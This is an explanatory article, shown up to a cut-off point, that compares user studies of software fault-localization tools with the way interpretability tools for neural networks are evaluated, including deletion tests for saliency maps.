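# Testing whether interpretability tools help humans find and fix model defects

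## Defects, failures and the tools meant to reveal them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on a large set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and no one can tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading them. Interpretability research tries to find out why, using tools that turn a model's internals, or its sensitivity to changes in the input, into something a person can read, such as a heat map, a list of words or a paragraph of text.

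Much interpretability research aimed at a full account of how networks compute, but the aim has lately become more practical. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now puts significant effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. A tool built for such work may show something true about a model without helping the person using it find and fix more of the model's defects. Software engineers have watched developers at work to find out whether tools that rank lines of code by how suspicious they are give this kind of help. They also have an older and more exact vocabulary for what goes wrong.

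### Failure and fault

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. Usually, part of the system's internal state has already gone wrong, and the fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of that wrong state. A fault can lie dormant for years if no input activates it.

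A small Python function in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Debugging* illustrates the difference. The function strips HTML markup from a text. It goes through the text character by character, switches a flag called `tag` on at `<` and off at `>`, and copies characters only while the flag is off. A second flag, `quote`, prevents a `>` inside a quoted attribute from ending the tag too early. For the input `<b>"foo"</b>` the function should return `"foo"` with its quotation marks, and it returns `foo` without them. That is the failure. The fault sits in the condition that decides when to flip the `quote` flag:

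`c == '"' or c == "'" and tag`

The condition was meant to hold for either kind of quotation mark inside a tag, but Python groups `and` before `or`, so it holds for every double quotation mark, inside a tag or not. The same fault causes another failure that looks quite different, in which the function leaves the tags in `"<b>foo</b>"`. It causes no failure in text without double quotation marks. The chapter calls the wrong code a "defect" and uses "fault" for the wrong program state. In research on fault localization, the automatic ranking of program statements by how likely each is to contain the fault, "fault" means the wrong code itself, so it is a synonym for "defect".

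Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, divide debugging into three activities. Localization identifies the statements responsible for the failure, understanding finds the root cause, and correction changes the code to remove it. In the HTML function, localization is easy because only one line deals with quotation marks. Understanding takes longer, because that line appears to take effect only inside a tag, which would make the failure impossible. The chapter's first hypothesis is that `tag` has the wrong value, but a check inserted into the loop refutes it. Another check shows that the condition is true even though `tag` is false. A test then shows that single quotation marks are not removed, which narrows the cause to how Python groups the condition, and adding one pair of parentheses corrects it.

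Evaluations of fault-localization tools have often skipped the middle activity, understanding the fault. They assume that a developer who looks at the faulty statement recognises the fault at once, which Parnin and Orso call perfect bug understanding. But a programmer debugging the HTML function could look at the faulty line and not see what is wrong with it.

Correction can also go wrong without anyone noticing. A programmer in a hurry could add a line that returns `"foo"` whenever the input is `<b>"foo"</b>`. The test then passes, but the fault is still there. *Introduction to Debugging* therefore requires a diagnosis to explain both how the code caused the failure and why the code is wrong. A programmer who can make the failure disappear by changing a line, but does not know why that line was wrong, has met only the first requirement, and the change may leave the fault in place.

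### When the program is a model

Suppose a company trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, and nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass while nearly all the camels stand on sand. The classifier can score well by learning to recognise sand. If someone then shows it a cow on a beach, it outputs "camel". The wrong label is the failure, and the learned rule that sand means camel is the fault. The fault stays dormant as long as the cows are on grass, so test photographs from the same collection will not expose it. Localization means tracing the label to the background of the picture. To understand the fault, a developer has to see that the classifier relies on the background instead of the animal, and why training on these photographs led to that. Correction requires removing the rule, not only fixing the label for this one photograph.

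The comparison with the HTML function is limited because no line of the classifier's code is wrong. The code multiplies matrices correctly, and the rule about sand exists only in the joint effect of many weights. Researchers are still studying how widely a network spreads a single piece of knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, in language models. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when the text concerns either the password cracker John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. Disabling that neuron to correct a mistake about the software could disturb the model's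 answers about the Bible. Shared code causes the same problem in ordinary programs, but there a programmer can copy the shared part and change only the copy.

The specification is also often missing. Nobody wrote down that the classifier must ignore the background, and it is not obvious that it should, since sand is useful evidence when the animal is a blur in the distance. The boundary is even vaguer in a language model, because developers may disagree about whether a response is courteous or flattering. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail even when it meets its specification, if the specification described the system's function inadequately. Their definition of a fault also includes the word "adjudged", which implies that somebody does the judging. For a model, the workable definition of a fault is a learned rule, association or objective that the developers did not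 want.

Repair differs too, because a developer cannot fix a learned rule by editing a line of code. The developer can instead train the model further, for example on photographs of cows on beaches, or edit its weights or activations directly. Either approach can stop the failure without removing the fault, much like the special case for `"foo"`. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

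### What the tools take in and what the user sees

Feature attribution, best known as saliency maps, is the oldest of the tools in common use. The user supplies one input and picks one output, for example the beach photograph and the score for "camel". The tool estimates how much each pixel contributes to that score, often by calculating how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and shows the results as a heat map over the picture. For text, it highlights some words more strongly than others.

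Most of the newer tools work on activations. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at each token is a list of numbers called an activation vector. The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 48 layers, and each vector has 1,600 entries. Tools that read or change such internals are called white-box tools, while black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs.

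The logit lens takes the activation vector from a middle layer and converts it into scores for every possible next token, using the calculation that the model normally applies only after the last layer. The user sees a grid with the tokens of the text along one side and the layers along the other. Each cell shows the highest-scoring next token at that position and layer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In one of its grids, GPT-2 is partway through the word "autoregressive", and a middle layer still gives the highest score to the ending of "autoreceptor". The post calls the method a lens because it brings out only part of the information in an activation.

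A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that breaks an activation vector *h* into a sum of standard parts:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *f* is that feature's current strength. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so that a handful of features accounts for any one activation. For each activation, the user gets a list of active features, each with a label that a person or another model wrote after reading the texts on which the feature is strongest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, applied the method to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model and found many features, including some related to deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. The need for the second network is disputed. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are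 Already Clean*, argues that researchers can read most neurons directly.

Steering vectors change the model's activations instead of describing them. The researcher runs the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Adding the difference to the activations during a new conversation pushes the model's behaviour in the corresponding direction. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to discover, the tool takes a question and returns the model's normal reply and a steered one, leaving the auditor to interpret the difference.

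An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It takes in activation vectors and a question in ordinary language, and gives the user a written answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that plays the game Taboo, dropping hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever stating it. The researchers run this model on a prompt, record its activations and insert them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, next to a question about the word. The oracle was trained on simpler tasks, such as predicting from the activations which words came just before or after, and none of its training examples came from models with secrets of this kind.

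Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², which rewards the verbalizer for putting more of the activation's information into words. This objective doesn't require readable prose, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary text summaries and then penalise drift from normal language, which keeps the text legible in practice. The user sees a few short paragraphs for each token.

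### Faithful, understood, useful

People who praise an interpretability tool often treat three claims as one: that its output is faithful to the model, that a person understands the output, and that the output improves what the person then does.

Faithfulness concerns only the tool and the model, and researchers can test it by intervening. When Claude Opus 4.6 writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the natural-language autoencoder's text at the line break mentions a rabbit, before the model has written the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed accordingly in roughly half of the attempts, so the text had captured something the model's output depends on. The same tool also makes false claims about the input. For example, its text for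 a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and can vary between sentences of the same output. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

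A faithful output can still be uninformative or misleading. A heat map that highlights the sand under the cow correctly shows where the classifier is sensitive, but not whether it is responding to the sand's colour, its texture or the cow's shadow. The automatically written description of the neuron that adds "John" covers the texts that activate the neuron but does not mention John. It may be accurate about when the neuron is active and still omit the neuron's effect, which is what a person would most need to know. Other outputs are too vague to help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

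An interpretability tool is useful if people do better with it than without it. Uplift measures this as the success rate of people with the tool minus that of similar people without it. A tester who understands the heat map perfectly gains nothing from it if an afternoon of photographing cows in unusual places would have exposed the same fault. Researchers can estimate faithfulness with proxy metrics, which they compute without any users, but to measure uplift they need people to attempt the task with and without the tool.

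An interpretability tool can be useful without being completely faithful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The autoencoder's texts repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker. These texts get details wrong often enough that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes, but this theme led the team to suspect faulty training data. When they inspected the data, they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language. The case study did not include a second team searching the same data without the tool, so it does not show how much longer that search would have taken or whether it would have failed.

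## What happened when developers used fault-localization tools

When a program fails a test, a developer usually reruns the test, pauses it at chosen lines (breakpoints), and checks the values of variables until they find a wrong one. Fault-localization tools are meant to shorten this search. The best-known family, spectrum-based fault localization, records which statements each of the developer's existing tests executes and gives high scores to statements that run mostly in failing tests.

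### How Tarantula ranks statements

Tarantula is an early and simple member of this family. Jones, Harrold and Stasko (2002), in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, introduced it as a way of colouring source code according to test results. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, turned the colours into a score for each statement *s*:

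suspiciousness(*s*) = (*f*ₛ / *F*) ÷ (*p*ₛ / *P* + *f*ₛ / *F*)

Here *F* and *P* are the numbers of failing and passing tests in the whole suite, and *f*ₛ and *p*ₛ are the numbers of those tests that execute *s*. The score is 0 for a statement that no failing test executes and 1 for a statement that only failing tests execute. Dividing by *F* and *P* keeps a large number of passing tests from outweighing a single failure.

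Jones and Harrold's example is a program called `mid`, which should print the middle of three numbers. Line 7 is faulty because it stores `y` as the answer instead of `x`. The program passes five tests, with inputs (3, 3, 5), (1, 2, 3), (3, 2, 1), (5, 5, 5) and (5, 3, 4). It fails the sixth, (2, 1, 3), because it prints 1 instead of 2.

| Line | Statement | Passing tests that run it (of 5) | Failing tests that run it (of 1) | Suspiciousness | Rank |
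|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read `x`, `y`, `z` | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 2 | `m = z` | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 3 | if `y < z` | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 4 | if `x < y` | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 3 |
| 5 | `m = y` | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 13 |
| 6 | else if `x < z` | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 7 | `m = y` (the fault) | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 8–12 | the branch for `y ≥ z` | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 13 |
| 13 | print `m` | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 7 |

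The only failing test runs line 7, so *f*ₛ / *F* is 1. One of the five passing tests also runs it, so *p*ₛ / *P* is 0.2, and the score is 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83. That passing test is (3, 3, 5), where `x` and `y` are equal, so the wrong assignment still gives the right answer. A stricter method that discards every statement run by any passing test would discard every line, including the faulty one. In Tarantula, a passing test lowers a line's score but doesn't rule the line out, so line 7 still ranks first. Statements with equal scores all get the worst rank that any of them could take, so lines 1, 2, 3 and 13 all have rank 7.

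### The inspection score

Researchers could compare such lists without asking anyone to debug. They took a program with a known fault, computed the ranking, and worked out how much of the program a developer would have to inspect before reaching the fault:

inspection score = rank of the faulty statement ÷ number of statements in the program

For `mid` this is 1/13, or about 8%, and lower is better. Jones and Harrold found that Tarantula's rankings were consistently better than those of four other techniques on the same set of programs.

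The score measures a developer's effort only if the developer reads the list from the top down without skipping and recognises the fault on reaching it. Rößler criticises both assumptions in *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, and calls the second "perfect bug understanding". Even `mid` gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because lines 5 and 7 contain exactly the same text and line 5 is correct. The ranked list doesn't explain why line 7 is wrong. A programmer has to work out that the program reaches it only when `y ≤ x < z`, so the middle number is `x`.

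### Parnin and Orso's experiment

Parnin and Orso tested these assumptions on people. Their participants were graduate students in software engineering at Georgia Tech who had learned about fault localization in their courses. Their experience ranged from very little to several years in industry. The main experiment had 24 participants, and a follow-up had another 10. The tool was a plugin for Eclipse, a common programming environment. It showed Tarantula's list, and clicking an entry opened the code at that line.

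Each participant had 30 minutes with each of two programs to explain a failure and propose a fix. The first program was a 2,403-line version of Tetris in which a square block moved upwards when the player tried to rotate it. The second was NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files, which rejected a valid file because it had lost part of a tag's name. Half the participants had the tool for Tetris and used ordinary debugging for NanoXML, and the other half did the reverse.

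On Tetris, participants took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds with the tool and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. NanoXML was harder, with 10 participants completing it compared with 18 for Tetris. The averages on NanoXML were 20 minutes 16 seconds with the tool and 22 minutes 30 seconds without it, which was also not a significant difference. Parnin and Orso had expected the tool to help more on the harder task but found no support for that.

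The tool probably did help competent programmers with the easier fault, the one in Tetris. Among the ten participants who finished both tasks, those with the tool took 8:51 on Tetris and those without it took 14:28, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the group is very small and includes only people who succeeded, partly with the tool's help, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two sides were alike. An earlier run with 34 students also found a significant advantage on Tetris, although a flaw in the NanoXML ranking spoiled the rest of that run.

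A tool's uplift depends on what people can do without it, so the different results on the two tasks may reflect the information participants were given rather than the tasks' difficulty. The NanoXML failure came with a stack trace, a printout of the chain of function calls that led to the error, so participants without the tool already had somewhere to start. The Tetris failure came with a screenshot and a description. Parnin and Orso acknowledge that the tool might have been less useful on Tetris if participants had also had a stack trace there.

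#### Moving the fault up and down the list

If the inspection score measures effort, moving the fault up the list should save time. In the follow-up experiment, all ten participants used the tool on both tasks, but half saw altered lists. Parnin and Orso moved the faulty statement from position 7 down to 35 for Tetris, and from 83 up to 16 for NanoXML.

The Tetris group with the worse ranking took 12:36, against 10:12 for the group with the original list. On NanoXML, the group with the better ranking was slower, at 18:30 against 15:12. Neither difference was significant, but with five people in each group only a very large effect would have been, so the result cannot show that rank is irrelevant. The logs show one reason rank might matter less than the score implies. Four of the participants with the altered Tetris list clicked on a statement in position 3 that was in the same function as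 the fault, so the position of the exact line hardly mattered for them.

#### How people read the list

The logs are also inconsistent with the first assumption. In 37% of their moves, participants jumped more than one position, and the average jump skipped ten. They also switched between moving down and up the list about ten times each. In the questionnaires, many said they had scanned the list for a statement that would confirm a hypothesis they already had. The exception was the participants who completed neither task, nearly all of whom went through the statements one after another, as the inspection score assumes.

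The second assumption was that people know a fault when they see it. To check it, Parnin and Orso looked at what participants did after first clicking on the faulty statement. The logs recorded such a click for ten people, one of whom then stopped using the tool. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average, and 61% of the time they spent came after that click. Some of this may have been sensible checking, since a person who suspects a line will want to look at the code around it. But ten minutes is a third of the time allowed for the task, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption.

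#### Rank 83 of 4,408

The NanoXML fault shows most clearly that a tool can score well and still be frustrating to use. The fault's original rank was 83 in a program of 4,408 lines, so a developer would have to inspect less than 2% of the code to find it. But the list participants saw had 82 wrong answers ahead of the right one, and several reported that they gave up on the tool because of the false positives. One participant, who already knew NanoXML, complained that the list was too long and gave too little context, and found breakpoints faster.

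Percentages also obscure how much more code developers must read as programs grow. In a program of four million lines, 2% is 80,000 lines, and no one will read that far. Parnin and Orso therefore recommended that researchers report the absolute rank. They also noticed that filtering the NanoXML list for words such as "colon" or "prefix" would have put the fault among the first five results. Combining the ranking with the developer's own guess about the failure would have helped more than considerably improving the ranking alone.

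One finding favours the tool but is not reflected in the completion times. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of orientations a square can have. Quite a few participants, all working without the tool, left that setting alone and changed the rotation code so that squares no longer moved, which removed the failure but left the fault in place. Parnin and Orso treat this as a preliminary observation and give no count, but it suggests that a list of suspicious statements can draw people towards the cause even when it does not make them faster.

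### Replies and replications

The paper was widely cited. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) found 104 publications that referred to it, about twenty of which took up one of its recommendations. The recommendation that caught on was easy to follow, and more researchers began to report absolute measures, such as how many faults a tool places in the top five, or the "wasted effort" of checking the correct statements ranked above the fault. These measures address the problem of program size but still assume that developers read the list in order and recognise the fault when they reach it. Ang and colleagues counted only five user studies since 2011.

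Two of the five studies, both from 2016, reached opposite conclusions. In *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2016) studied 207 people on 17 debugging tasks, by far the most participants of the five. They tracked where participants focused in the code and found that fault localization tended not to make debugging more efficient, and may even have slightly weakened people's ability to detect faults. Participants who looked only briefly at the source code at first tended to debug inefficiently, and they usually just skimmed the statements the tool had flagged. According to Ang and colleagues, fault localization didn't help regardless of how accurate the ranking was, and inaccurate rankings could make debugging take longer.

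The tool could plausibly do harm if people given a list of suspect lines skip the reading that would have told them what the program is supposed to do. They would reach the faulty line sooner but be less able to judge it. But the tasks were a poor test of the tool's value, because someone who can read the whole program in a few minutes doesn't need help deciding where to look. The faults were artificial ones in seven toy programs of 17 to 500 lines, and the participants were third-year college students.

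Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) made that criticism in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* and ran a study in reply. They recruited 36 professional developers with three to four years' experience from two Chinese outsourcing companies. They chose 16 real bugs from four open-source Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines and gave each developer four to repair.

Xia and colleagues simulated the tools in this study. For each bug, they shuffled the statements that ran during the tests, then moved the faulty one to a position from 1 to 5 for the "accurate" tool or from 6 to 10 for the "mediocre" tool. Participants saw only the top ten entries and did not know which tool they had.

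| Group (12 developers, 48 repair attempts) | Position of the fault | Bugs repaired | Average minutes per repaired bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool | 1 to 5 | 47 | 11.38 |
| Mediocre tool | 6 to 10 | 45 | 16.35 |
| No tool | no list | 37 | 26.45 |

The differences are large and statistically significant, but the tests appear to count every repaired bug as a separate observation even though each developer contributed up to four, which overstates the certainty. The averages also leave out failed attempts. The group without a tool failed most often, so this omission probably makes that group look better than it was.

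The list helped developers repair one bug, in which a statistical function gave wrong answers because the code divided a whole number by two and lost the fraction. All three developers without a tool failed to repair it. One had guessed correctly that some operation was losing precision, but the project, a mathematics library, had too many operations to check. The three developers with the accurate tool repaired it in about 7, 8 and 16 minutes. One of these found the faulty statement second in the list, set a breakpoint there, and saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction.

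The developer recognised the fault after running the program and looking at a value, so this is not perfect bug understanding, and Xia and colleagues do not claim that it is. The tool reduced the number of guesses worth testing. Nearly all the participants worked this way, forming a suspicion and then running the program to check it.

#### Why rank mattered this time

Xia and colleagues found that people were significantly faster when the fault was ranked in the top five than when it was ranked sixth to tenth, whereas Parnin and Orso had found no effect of rank. The two results are compatible, because hardly anyone looks at either position when a fault moves from 83 to 16. In Xia and colleagues' recordings, about three quarters of the developers or more went through the first five statements in order, but only a third continued in order to the sixth. After that, they picked entries at random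 or went back to ordinary debugging. So the first assumption behind the inspection score holds for roughly five entries, and large improvements in the ranking below that point can fail to help anyone.

The setting favoured the tools in two ways. Participants received the failing test and the passing tests but no description of the bug, so the control group had little information to help them find it. The tools also ranked the fault in the top ten for every bug, which cannot be guaranteed in real use. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study tools whose accuracy varies. After two misleading lists, a developer may well ignore a third that is correct.

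People with the mediocre tool were about ten minutes faster than those without a tool, even though its first five entries were random statements from the test run. Perhaps they simply reached positions 6 to 10, which is easy in a list of ten. Some of them gave another explanation. One, who had not known where to begin in an unfamiliar project, said that inspecting the listed statements had gradually made the program clear, even when the faulty one came low in the list. If so, part of the benefit came from having any starting points at all. Giving another group ten random statements, none of them faulty, would have separated the two explanations, but the study had no such group. Rößler's paper describes a plan for a similar study but no results. Programming students would be able to request random feedback, a conventional ranking or the output of a new tool, under neutral names that hid which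 was which.

Another study in the survey by Ang and colleagues favoured the tools. The developers of GZoltar, an Eclipse plugin that displays suspiciousness scores as interactive diagrams of the program, gave it to some of 40 participants. Those who used it found an artificial fault 9 minutes 17 seconds faster on average than the rest. GZoltar calculated the scores with an ordinary formula, but its display was new and let users see the suspicious code in relation to the program's structure.

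### Does a fault have one location?

All of these experiments, and the inspection score, require someone to decide in advance which statement is faulty. Researchers usually choose the lines that the original developers changed to fix the bug. Rößler objects that such a fix is an accidental choice among many possible ones, and that a bug has no single right location.

For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues had twelve people, eleven of them professional software engineers, debug 27 real errors in `find` and `grep`, two standard Unix programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. The participants had no fault-localization tool. For each error, they named the places in the code needed to explain it, wrote a diagnosis and submitted a patch. The resulting collection, DBGBench, is meant as a benchmark for debugging tools.

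On average, ten of the twelve participants gave essentially the same diagnosis of an error, and for most errors more than three quarters independently named the same location as the most important. A typical diagnosis referred to about ten statements in three or four separate stretches of code, often in different functions or files.

Participants agreed much less about repairs than about causes. For 18 of the 27 errors, at least one participant found a correct fix based on a different idea from the official one. Rößler was therefore right that the location of the fix is partly arbitrary, but the location of the cause is less so, because professionals working separately agreed on it.

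An error in `find` shows how this affects the scoring. A user who asks for files less than two days old gets files that are exactly two days old. One function reads the minus sign in "-2" and moves a pointer past it. When the program calls the function again, the pointer is already past the sign, so the function parses the argument as a request for an exact match. An explanation of the error has to mention both calls and the line that moves the pointer. The official patch left these lines unchanged and added two new ones, which save and restore the pointer's position. By the usual convention, this bug therefore has no faulty statement for a tool to rank. Ochiai, a widely used successor to Tarantula, gives a high score to one of the lines that the practitioners named, but 25 other statements have the same score.

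The patches are also relevant to Parnin and Orso's observation about Tetris. Of 290 submitted patches, 282 (97%) passed the test that had exposed the error. Böhme and colleagues reviewed the code and judged only 182 (63%) correct. Of the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed the error only in part, 19 treated the symptom, for instance by deleting the check that had reported the error, and 7 changed something that was not supposed to change, such as a third-party library. So professionals also remove failures and leave faults in the code. An experiment that counts a task as complete when the test passes would have recorded nearly all of these patches as successes.

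### Tools that show more than a line of code

If people fail to recognise faults because a bare line tells them too little, a tool that shows more should do better. The evidence for this is older than Tarantula, and at first it was discouraging. Program slicing, which Mark Weiser proposed around 1980, selects all the statements that could have affected a given variable, so that a developer who sees a wrong value can ignore the rest. According to Parnin and Orso's review of the early experiments, Weiser and a colleague found no improvement when programmers used a slicing tool on a 100-line program. When they switched to a 25-line program and a narrower kind of slice, printed on paper, people found some of the bugs faster. Another group, testing six students, saw no significant difference on programs of about 400 lines, but did see one for some programs of 52 lines or fewer. A benefit limited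 to programs this short is not much use in real debugging.

Whyline did much better. Andrew Ko and Brad Myers built it to let a user click on part of a running program's display, choose a question such as "why is this rectangle blue?", and see the statements responsible. The user can then ask further questions about those statements. Whyline relies on slicing, but it starts from the failure the user sees and leads back step by step. Parnin and Orso describe a study with 20 people and two real bugs from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line design program, in which Whyline users finished twice as fast as people with an ordinary debugger. ArgoUML was by far the largest program in the experiments they reviewed.

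A team that included Orso later applied the lessons of the 2011 study in a tool called Enlighten, described in *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). Enlighten uses a suspiciousness ranking to pick one function call from the failing test, then shows the developer the call's inputs and outputs and asks whether they are right. It never asks the developer to judge a line of code. The tool uses the answers to update the ranking and pick the next call.

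Their example is a stack, a pile of numbers from which a program can remove only the top one. A counter holds the number of items. The function that removes an item, `pop`, is faulty because it lowers the counter even when the stack is empty. The failing test empties the stack with `clear`, calls `pop`, and then crashes when `peek` tries to read the top item.

The ordinary ranking puts the line in `clear` first because only the failing test calls that function. Enlighten therefore starts with `clear` and shows that the counter was 0 after the call. The developer confirms that this is correct, and the score of `clear` drops. The next question is about `peek`, and the developer notices that the counter was already −1 when the call began, so the fault must be earlier. The third question shows that the counter was 0 before a call to `pop` and −1 after it. Most programmers will now see the fault,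 although the faulty line looks normal because it only subtracts one from a counter.

Li and colleagues tested Enlighten on 24 graduate students with at least three years' programming experience. Each student did one task with Enlighten and one with debugging methods of their choice. Everyone succeeded on the two easier faults, taking an average of 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 without it. On the two harder faults, everyone using Enlighten succeeded, in an average of 9.5 minutes. Only seven of the twelve students working without it succeeded, and those seven took an average of 23.2 minutes.

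One of the harder tasks was the NanoXML fault from Parnin and Orso's study, for which a ranked list had produced no measurable benefit. Enlighten instead presented users with values and questions. All six participants who had this task with Enlighten found the fault, in 9.3 minutes on average. Of the six without it, four succeeded, in about 24 minutes. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, since the participants were different and those in the later one could ask the researchers what a piece of code was supposed to do. But both experiments had control groups using ordinary debugging, and only Enlighten's users clearly outperformed theirs.

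Li and colleagues also ran Enlighten with a simulated user, a program that answered every question by consulting a correct version of the code. The simulated user needed at most ten questions for 96% of the artificial faults and 85% of the real ones. The human participants needed 67% more questions on average than this ideal user would have, although most needed exactly the same number, so a minority must have needed many more. The simulation was therefore a fair guide to the typical session but not to the bad ones. Several participants were used to looking for faults in code and had to learn to look for them in values. They said they had spent a long time reading the code of the function in question before realising they didn't need to.

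A tool can also propose a repair. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave people machine-written patches to help them debug. Participants valued the patches for identifying the problem quickly, but doubted that such patches could fix complicated bugs or reach root causes. They said they would have used the patches with more confidence if they had better understood the buggy code and its tests.

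### How much weight the evidence can bear

The mixed results may depend on how much information people started with. Ranked lists helped most when people had little else to go on, as on Tetris with no stack trace and in Xia and colleagues' study with no description of the bug. They helped least when there was a stack trace or the whole program fitted on a few screens. Another study that Ang and colleagues review found the same pattern for a tool that searches the source code for text resembling a bug report. It was useful when the report contained little information and unlikely to be useful when the report was already detailed. No experiment varied the starting information while keeping everything else the same, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, a tool has no fixed benefit, since the same list may save a newcomer half an hour but not help someone who has a good error message.

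The evidence for tools that show values and answer questions comes from fewer people. The Whyline study had 20 participants and two bugs, and the Enlighten study had 24 participants and four bugs. In both studies, the tool's inventors compared it with ordinary debugging. Li and colleagues did not include a group using a ranked list because earlier studies had found no measurable advantage from such lists, and they named a direct comparison as future work. Tools of this kind therefore probably help, but it is less certain that they help more than a short, accurate list would.

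The samples are small partly because user studies are expensive. Böhme and colleagues wrote to more than 2,000 developers, advertised on freelance platforms and invited 89 people, but ended up with 12, whom they paid $540 each for two to three days of work. Students are cheaper to hire but may not be able to replace professionals. In a pilot, five students submitted a total of five patches in a day, while the professionals in the main study each spent about 21 hours working through 27 errors. The expense and effort probably help explain why such studies are rare. Of the 82 papers on automated debugging and repair that Böhme and colleagues found in major conferences from 2011 to 2016, 11 included a user study, and only three of those involved professionals and real errors.

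The tools are also old. Tarantula dates from 2002, and all of these experiments came before programmers could ask a language model to explain a failure and write the patch, so the times and success rates are weak evidence about debugging today. The finding about measurement should still apply. For years researchers improved a score that rested on two claims about human behaviour. When they watched people work, one claim held for about the first five entries of a list and the other hardly at all. The same doubt applies to saliency maps, which also mark the suspicious places in an input and leave the user to work out what is wrong with them.

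## How interpretability tools are scored without a user

The inspection score let researchers compare debugging tools without watching anyone debug, and interpretability researchers have several scores like it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) placed such scores in a three-level scheme.

In an application-grounded evaluation, the level closest to real use, people do the real task with the tool, as when doctors diagnose patients. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, so researchers can recruit lay participants instead of paying specialists. In one such task, forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy metric instead of participants.

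Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxy metrics most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them. They also accepted proxies for methods too immature to test on people and for cases where such tests would be unethical. They left open which proxies suit which real tasks. Several of the metrics below came into common use before anyone had compared them with how well users perform.

### Removing what the map highlights

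If a heat map marks the pixels a classifier relies on, removing those pixels should change the classifier's answer. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, based the deletion test on this idea. They rank an image's pixels by importance, paint over them with a constant colour from the most important down, and record the probability that the classifier still gives to its original label. If *p*(*t*) is that probability after they have removed a fraction *t* of the pixels, then

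deletion score = area under the curve *p*(*t*) from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1

In the deletion test, a low score is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example in which covering about 4% of the pixels, in the order given by Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, changed the classification.

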